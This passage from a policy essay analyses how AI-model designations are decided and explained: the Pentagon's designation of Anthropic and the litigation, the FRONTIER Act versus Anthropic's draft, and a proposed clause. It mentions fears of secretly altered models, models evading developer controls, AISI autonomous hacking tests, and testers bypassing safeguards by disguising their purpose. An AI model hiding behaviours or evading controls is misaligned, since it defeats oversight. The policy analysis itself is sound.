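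The disadvantage is that changing the law takes time. Suppose the department advises in January 2027 that better training methods have made models dangerous at half the present threshold. If legislators agreed and passed an ordinary bill that September, it would normally take effect in January 2028, when the next report would be due. In the meantime, a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations without being covered by the law. If legislators did nothing, the threshold would stay the same and nobody would have to explain why. The British Treasury is just as free to ignore the Financial Policy Committee, but a legislature has a better excuse, because 120 members who voted for different reasons can't easily agree on one explanation.

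### The Pentagon designates Anthropic

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, had supplied US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

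According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

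| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 February | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refuses |
| 27 February, a Friday | President Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces online that he is directing the designation and that no military contractor may do business with the company |
| 2 March, a Monday | Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, completes a four-page memorandum of reasons |
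| 3 March | Hegseth signs the formal determination |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives the decision |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and Washington |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California suspends the measures challenged there |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend a parallel designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules that the measures were unlawful |
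| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Hegseth had used two laws, so there were two cases. Anthropic received two letters on the same day, one under section 3252 of the military code and the other under section 4713 of the procurement code, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Lin decided the case under the first law, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case under the second.

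### Advice, determination and notice to Congress

Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems without the hearing a contractor would normally get. Congress wrote the provision in 2010 with sabotage by hostile powers in mind. It replaced the hearing with a series of internal steps, and the department's regulations add more. As written, these steps set fairly demanding requirements for taking advice and giving reasons.

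| Required step | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|
| A risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence | Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic |
| A joint recommendation from senior officials, after consultation | The under secretary for acquisition and the Chief Information Officer recommended the designation |
| A written determination that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | Hegseth signed one that asserted both points but discussed no alternative |
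| Notice to congressional committees, explaining which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not do | Hegseth sent six identical notices without that explanation |

An obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon told the court that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned that problem in his memorandum.

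Hegseth had announced the designation before any of his officials recommended it. Gordon Brown had also made his view on cannabis known before the drug advisers reported, but those advisers did not work for him and recommended the opposite. Michael and his colleagues were Hegseth's subordinates, and he had already told the department to make the designation, so their recommendation is weak evidence that anyone had independently examined the risk.

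### Two accounts of the risk

The Pentagon argued that it could not trust Anthropic. Michael wrote that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He thought the two restrictions gave the company an "operational veto". He also complained that the company had grown more hostile in the press and that one of its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an operation.

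Anthropic answered that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors tested each new model before use.

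The Pentagon then accepted that access to an installed model was not its true concern, and argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a future version with hidden changes. That is possible in principle, and testing may not find every hidden behaviour in a large model. But the Pentagon also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's "black box" model, so its case depended on the company's intentions.

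### What the courts held about the reasons

Lin ruled that the reasons failed on several grounds, the first being the legal definition. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system or otherwise subvert it. She read this as aimed at covert acts, so it did not cover a company that openly insisted on a contract term and explained why.

She also rejected the argument that the missing steps were harmless. She thought better information might have changed Hegseth's mind, even though he was plainly committed to his decision, and nobody could know what Congress would have done with a proper notice. The committees had not asked him for more. A duty to explain a decision to legislators achieves little if they don't read the explanation, and in this case it took a lawsuit to establish that no explanation had been given.

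Finally, Lin found that the stated reasons appeared to be a pretext. The memorandum was ready one business day after Hegseth's announcement, and the record from two years of working together documented no supply-chain concern. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here".

The government argued that continuing to negotiate proved the dispute was not about Anthropic's speech. But the Pentagon had told the court that it feared secret changes to Claude whatever its contractual rights were, so a signed contract would not have removed that danger. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair process. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

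In the clean air cases, judges had asked whether the agency's reasons answered the evidence. Lin also asked whether the stated reasons were the real ones. A minister can satisfy a duty to publish reasons with a competent document written after the decision, and a court is likely to detect this only if it can also see dates, drafts and emails.

The D.C. Circuit was much more willing to accept the Pentagon's judgement. In April it weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing military AI purchases during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label for Claude* (2026). *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026)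 quotes his view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The rulings concern different laws, so the later one does not overturn Lin's. But the judges disagree about how much evidence a prediction needs. Katsas thought a military customer might reasonably worry about a supplier that had refused certain military work, while Lin thought nobody had explained the "inferential leap" from open refusal to secret sabotage. The more a designation depends on what a company might do in future, the harder it is for a court to call the explanation inadequate. The same difficulty with predictions arose in *Hindawi*, the English parole case.

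The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in Pentagon work. But Lin's ruling struck down the much wider ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no legal basis. Lin also ruled against eight other agencies that had cut off Claude on the President's instruction. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the Washington case as still open in November 2026.

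### Two plans for stopping a dangerous model

The main frontier AI proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It was in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. In October, Politico published a confidential draft plan that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Both plans rely on outside evaluators to warn of a model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, but they differ on what happens after a warning.

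| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the largest developers? | Organisations that the Commerce Department licenses | Organisations that certify themselves and register with the department |
| When must they report an imminent danger? | Within 72 hours of identifying it | Within 72 hours of finishing the assessment |
| Who can block the model? | The Commerce Secretary | A federal court, if the department asks |
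| What must a court be shown? | The developer must show that the Secretary's final order was arbitrary or unlawful | The department must prove the danger, and the court defers to nobody |

FRONTIER and Anthropic's draft also differ slightly in the dangers they cover. FRONTIER covers help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Anthropic's draft as covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's controls, so a model that helped someone make nerve gas would apparently fall outside it.

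Under FRONTIER, the Secretary must put the facts and principal reasons for a final order in writing, publish them with any necessary redactions, and send them to Congress within three days. The Secretary must also consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who would run the new system, but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary need not mention the Under Secretary's advice in the written reasons. Because the Secretary also appoints the Under Secretary, a disagreement between them might never become public.

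The bill requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods for making one, so a Secretary who has published none can skip the assessment.

Emergency orders would work quickly. Suppose that on 10 March the Secretary serves a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary view of the danger. It lasts at most 45 days, until 24 April. The developer has until 20 March to request a hearing within the department. If it asks on the last day, the decision is due by 19 April, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. A final order can last 90 days and is renewable on fresh findings. The developer can ask a court to examine the reasons for either order only after a final order is issued, so no court will examine them if the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse.

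This would worry a developer with Anthropic's experience. Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. FRONTIER allows an immediate claim that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional, but it is doubtful whether that would cover a complaint that a particular order was retaliatory.

Anthropic's draft would require the department to convince a judge before blocking a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, accepts that the draft has better provisions than FRONTIER on company security and loss of containment, but argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the court would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving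 the model available. This omission may matter less than Calvin fears, because the department would already have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. The time needed to prove that risk seems a more serious weakness, especially if people can download the model while the department prepares its case.

### Who might capture the evaluators

Safety advocates see regulatory capture in Anthropic's draft, which they think protects the company from regulators at the public's expense. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects self-certifying evaluators to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". This objection is strong because developers may pay the evaluators, so long as the fee does not depend on the result, and an evaluator that finds too many problems could still lose next year's contract. The Commerce Department could not set standards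 for the evaluators' work.

After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

FRONTIER would require evaluators to prove their independence from the industry to get a licence, which the department could revoke, but developers would still hire them. The licensing depends on a capable office in the department, and the post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill hardly sets one up.

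Others use "regulatory capture" to mean that large companies support rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The sponsors tried to avoid this. A supporter quoted by Jay Obernolte's office says that tying duties to heavy spending on AI lets smaller innovators get on with their work. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed evaluator. A smaller company could therefore build a dangerous model with no evaluator obliged to report it, although the Secretary could still issue an order if the danger was discovered some other way.

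The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary must review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged, which is more than SB 53 requires of California's legislators. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given ability, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^26 operations takes 8 × 10^25 and falls below the 10^26 threshold. Congress would have to pass another law to cover such a model.

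States could not easily fill the gap, because both plans would override much of the state law on frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 among the statutes that FRONTIER's clause is meant to override. Supporters prefer one national standard to fifty different ones. But if FRONTIER passed, California's Department of Technology might be advising on definitions that the state could no longer use to impose new duties.

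### When the Secretary does nothing

FRONTIER requires the Secretary to give reasons for blocking a model, lifting a blocking order, or refusing a developer's request to lift one. The Secretary need not give reasons for taking no action after an evaluator's warning. The twice-yearly report to Congress must list the orders that the Secretary issued, renewed or withdrew, but need not list the warnings that led to no order.

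Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can help amateurs attack power stations. The Secretary takes no action, either because the report seems exaggerated or because the developer's chief executive has lobbied against intervening. The evaluator must tell the department within seven days if an earlier clean assessment no longer holds, and state attorneys general can opt in to receive such reports, so a few outsiders might learn of the danger. They could ask the Secretary for an explanation, but the emergency-order section would not entitle them to one.

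## How a duty to explain could be written for AI designations

Adding one sentence to the FRONTIER Act would oblige the Commerce Secretary to explain why they ignored an evaluator's warning. It is less clear that anyone would learn much from the explanation. Most of the evidence on this comes from company boards, which have been explaining their departures from the Cadbury Code and its successors for over thirty years.

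### Do explanations inform anyone?

Faure-Grimaud, Arcot and Bruno (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, checked the annual reports of 245 large British non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 against eight provisions of the code then in force. Counting each provision in each year separately, they found 1,576 departures. Companies gave no explanation for 17 per cent of these, and most of the explanations they did give were vague. Reuters, for instance, had not named a senior independent director in 1999 because it thought one "unnecessary at present". The researchers called an explanation specific only if it contained something a reader could check, such as another company's statement that three directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. By their rough count, two in every ten departures had no explanation, six had an unconvincing one and two had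 a genuine one.

*A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance* (Shrives and Brennan, 2015) compared companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London Stock Exchange, in 2004–05 and 2011–12. Departures fell from 537 to 253. Explanations grew slightly longer, and around 60 per cent of companies both named the provision they had departed from and gave a full explanation, up from fewer than 40 per cent. But 60 per cent of explanations in 2011–12 were not specific, compared with 55 per cent in 2004–05, and about a quarter were inadequate or missing. No auditor raised a concern about any company's compliance.

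Results were similar elsewhere in Europe. The European Commission's *The EU corporate governance framework* (2011) cited a study that found most explanations unsatisfactory and monitoring weak in many countries. Guberna's *Study on Monitoring and Enforcement Practices in Corporate Governance* gives that study's sample as 270 listed companies in 18 member states.

British reviews since then have been mixed. In 2025 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now maintains the Code, praised "clear, meaningful and context-specific" explanations, according to ICAEW's *Governance reporting* (2025). A year later the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) called the quality of explanations inconsistent. It found that 39 of 100 companies had departed from the Code, up from 25, though the Code had changed in between.

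Shareholders were supposed to punish bad explanations, and mostly they didn't. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that companies tended to repeat the same poor explanation every year until they gave up and complied. The supermarket chain Morrisons departed from six of the eight provisions with little or no explanation, and its shareholders left it alone until it issued a profit warning in 2004. Yet the explanations were worth reading. Shares in companies that complied or gave specific reasons returned over 12 per cent a year more than shares in companies that departed with vague reasons or none. (The comparison allowed for company size but not for momentum, the tendency of rising shares to keep rising, so the true figure may be lower.)

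Shareholders' lack of interest in explanations is probably the finding that applies least to ministers. Ministers depart from advice rarely and in public, so opposition politicians, journalists and the losing side's lawyers have good reason to read the explanation. The finding that explanations are vague applies better, since Philp's "broader view" on nitrous oxide would not have counted as specific, and the EPA explained itself better only when judges could reject its reasons.

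A duty to explain could also discourage ministers from departing openly from advice. In March, the FRC (2026) complained that investors and their advisers treat departures with suspicion, so companies declare full compliance even when another arrangement would suit them better. The FRC's *Improving the Quality of Comply or Explain Reporting* found that some companies claiming full compliance had undisclosed departures. A minister who fears bad publicity could likewise announce that the government accepts the advice, then exempt many of the products it covers or never make the rules.

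### How fast the models change

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them without human help. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to completely break through a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

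AISI then built Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that these two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) adds that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. A misconfiguration affected the test, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

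| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| AISI's report on the small network to its report on Zero Energy | Under 8 months |
| OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, then launches GPT-6.2 Astra | About 11 weeks |
| AISI finishes testing GPT-6.2 Astra, then publishes | 18 days |
| Ofcom's advice on online safety to its register of services | 28 months |

gentic.news, a minor AI news site, reports that AISI cut its estimate of how long AI takes to double in cyber capability from 8 months to 4.7 between November 2025 and February 2026. If the faster rate held for 28 months, capability would double about six times, a roughly sixtyfold increase. At the slower rate the increase would be elevenfold. Nobody should trust either projection that far ahead, but a threshold that was sensible when the regulator proposed it could be badly out of date by the time it took effect.

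AISI cannot legally designate a model on the basis of its finding. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI as a research organisation within the science department. The minister cannot designate a model either, because Britain has no AI Act. The Treasury could designate OpenAI, but only as a supplier on which the financial sector depends. The AI amendment that the government tabled in October might give ministers a broader power. The European Commission has the power to designate models in the EU, and the US Commerce Secretary would gain a similar power if the FRONTIER Act passed.

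Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that when OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework and delayed public access. AISI's results support that rating, but the rating has no legal force and OpenAI could rewrite the framework.

### A model clause

The draft below assumes a country with an AI regulator outside the minister's department. The periods are guesses at what would be workable.

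1. The regulator may advise the minister at any time to designate a model or a kind of AI system, or to change or end a designation. The minister must ask for advice before doing any of these things, and the regulator must reply within 14 days. It publishes its advice on the day of delivery, with its findings separate from its recommendation.
2. The minister decides within 30 days on a single model, and within 90 days on a threshold or a kind of system.
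3. The minister publishes reasons with every decision. For any material departure, they must identify the findings the minister disputes and the evidence against them, or explain why the minister weighs the same findings differently. They must also state what risk remains and what evidence would change the decision. A minister who accepts the advice must answer the main objections to it. Missing the deadline counts as refusal, and the minister then owes reasons within seven days. The regulator, the company or anyone the decision puts at risk can ask a court to review the reasons.
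4. The minister may send advice back once, with published questions. The regulator answers within 14 days, and the minister's deadline moves back by the time it takes.
5. If waiting could cause grave harm that nobody could undo, the regulator may designate a single model temporarily. Its developer may keep existing customers but may not widen access or let people download the model. The restriction ends when the minister publishes a decision with reasons, or after 60 days. The regulator may not renew it on the same evidence, and the developer can challenge it in court immediately.
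6. The minister appoints the regulator's board for single six-year terms that end in different years, and publishes reasons for each choice. The minister can remove a member only for incapacity, misconduct or a serious conflict of interest, and only if a judge confirms it. Members stay until their successors arrive, and may not work for an AI developer during their term or for two years afterwards.
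7. With each decision, the minister and the regulator list their contacts about it with AI companies, lobbyists and foreign governments.
8. The minister and the regulator may withhold details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but must mark each gap. The court and a small committee of MPs can read the full text.

If the regulator publishes its advice on the day it delivers it, ministers have no time to ask for a softer version. They could still lobby the regulator beforehand, but those conversations would be on the list of contacts. The regulator has to separate its findings from its recommendation so that a court can tell which one the minister rejected. This was unclear in the American ozone case.

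Thirty days is very short for the British government, but Donelan's officials needed only a week to recommend accepting Ofcom's thresholds. A 90-day limit for individual models would also be longer than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the minister would often be deciding about a model its developer had already replaced.

The list of what reasons must contain is based on company practice. The law firm BCLP, summarising FRC advice, says a good explanation gives the background, a convincing rationale, the risks and what the company is doing about them, and a date by which it intends to comply. Ministers may never intend to comply, so the clause instead requires them to say what would change their minds. Philp would have had to say whether he disputed the finding on anti-social behaviour and, if so, on what evidence. This much detail will attract lawsuits, which is the main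 reason to keep the list short.

The clause lets the minister send advice back only once because the Commission kept Translarna on sale for almost a year, partly by asking EMA to reconsider. If important evidence turns up later, the regulator can issue new advice.

Temporary designation is the part most open to objection, because it lets unelected officials hold back a product. Sixty days is most of the eleven weeks between the two Astra models, so a mistaken designation could erase most of a developer's lead over its rivals. The power therefore covers only irreversible harm, and the developer can go to court on the first day. FRONTIER would not allow that for most complaints about a provisional order. British drug law already allows temporary control, but the Home Secretary imposes it. Here the regulator holds the power, so a minister who wants the model on sale gains nothing by staying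 silent.

Ministers who find advice hard to reject will be tempted to replace the advisers, as American officials did. The board therefore needs more protection as the rest of the clause gets stronger. AISI could not do this job in its present form because it is part of the minister's own department. The two-year ban on industry jobs will put off some good candidates, because many people who understand these models work for the companies that make them. A shorter ban might be a fair compromise.

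The list of contacts includes foreign governments because an American trade deal changed NICE's threshold. Dates helped Judge Lin see that the Pentagon had written its reasons after announcing its decision. A list would give other judges and journalists the same kind of evidence, although it would not prove that anyone gave in to pressure.

AISI published success rates, hours and costs for the models it tested. These figures give outsiders most of what they need to judge a designation without explaining how to carry out an attack. Ministers may still be tempted to withhold embarrassing findings by labelling them security risks, but the MPs who read the full text could at least say publicly that an omission was unjustified.

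### One model, day by day

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on a Friday. On the Monday before, the regulator reports that Heron, with its safeguards off, broke into a simulated hospital network in nine of ten runs.

| Day | What happens | Effect under the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The regulator advises designation and designates Heron temporarily | The advice is public, and the developer must postpone the release |
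| 2 | The developer asks a court to lift the restriction | The judge hears the case on day 6 and refuses |
| 9 | The developer's chief executive meets the minister | The meeting goes on the list of contacts |
| 12 | The minister sends the advice back, asking what Heron does with its safeguards on | The minister has 18 days left once the regulator answers |
| 24 | The regulator answers that safeguards blocked open requests, but testers who disguised their purpose got through in six of ten runs | The minister's new deadline is day 42 |
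| 40 | The minister refuses to designate Heron | The reasons and the list of contacts come out, and the restriction ends |

The minister's question was fair, and the answer makes the refusal harder to defend. In the published reasons, the minister might accept the figure of six in ten but argue that hospitals will gain more from using Heron to find their own weaknesses than they will lose to attackers. A court would probably let that stand as a judgement about priorities. If the minister claimed instead that the safeguards work, the minister would need to give evidence against the regulator's second set of tests.

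If the minister had not responded by day 42, the law would have treated the silence as a refusal and required reasons by day 49. Heron would have stayed under restriction until the minister gave those reasons, or until day 60.

Even with the clause, the minister may be wrong about Heron, but hospitals would have had 40 days' warning and everyone would know who made the decision.

### Letting the regulator decide

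The chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a single AI regulator that both sets and enforces policy. Such a regulator could have designated Heron on day 0, with no further steps. Each later step gave the developer another chance to lobby, and in the online safety case ministers took 201 days to reach the answer Ofcom had already given them. Britain also took the power to set interest rates away from the Chancellor, and few people now want to return it.

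A politician set the Bank of England's inflation target of 2.5 per cent. An AI regulator with no such target would itself have to decide how much danger to hospitals to accept in return for helping the people who defend them.

Ministers could set a standard, for example that a model is high-risk if it breaks into a hardened test network in more than half its runs, at less than £1,000 each. GPT-6.2 Astra would qualify and GPT-5.6 Sol would not. The regulator could then designate models by itself, and the minister's duty to explain would apply only to changes in the standard. For routine cases, this would be better than the clause, provided somebody kept the test up to date. That may be difficult. AISI's chief executive wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

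### Letting the minister decide

The October amendment leans towards ministers and leaves the detail to later regulations. This is defensible because voters can remove a minister, who may also know of secret intelligence or diplomatic commitments that a regulator does not. And a minister who must defend every departure in court may follow bad advice because it is safer.

That last point is right, and the clause only reduces the problem, by making ministers answer objections even when they accept advice. The argument from urgency is weaker, because a minister who wants to designate a model has to wait at most 14 days for advice and can then reject it and explain why. Hegseth designated Anthropic within a week of his ultimatum, on the advice of his own subordinates. Waiting two weeks for independent advice might not have changed his mind, but the advice would have shown Congress and the judges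 whether anyone outside his department saw the same risk.

### Putting a formula in the statute

Legislators can avoid disputes over designation by writing a threshold into the law, as California did with 10^26 training operations. Developers then know before they start training whether the law will cover their system. There is nobody to lobby about a particular company, and the duties apply from the day of release, without waiting for advice and a decision.

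A formula based on computation, like the EU's and California's thresholds, is a poor guide to what a model can do, and legislators may need a year to change it. It works better as a first layer that designates the largest models automatically, leaving the regulator and the minister to consider the ones it misses.

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues offer a way to decide how much to leave to comply-or-explain. For each provision of the company code, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. Where unexplained departures outnumbered specific explanations, they thought flexibility was worth little, and that little would be lost by making two such provisions compulsory, since nearly every company already followed them. Parliament could apply the same test to ministers. If, after some years, ministers hardly ever gave a checkable reason for departing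 from advice on a kind of AI system, Parliament could remove their discretion and define in statute which of those systems are high-risk. But it would probably have few cases to judge from. The company study counted more than 1,500 departures, whereas British ministers answered 14 pieces of drug advice in three years and rejected one.
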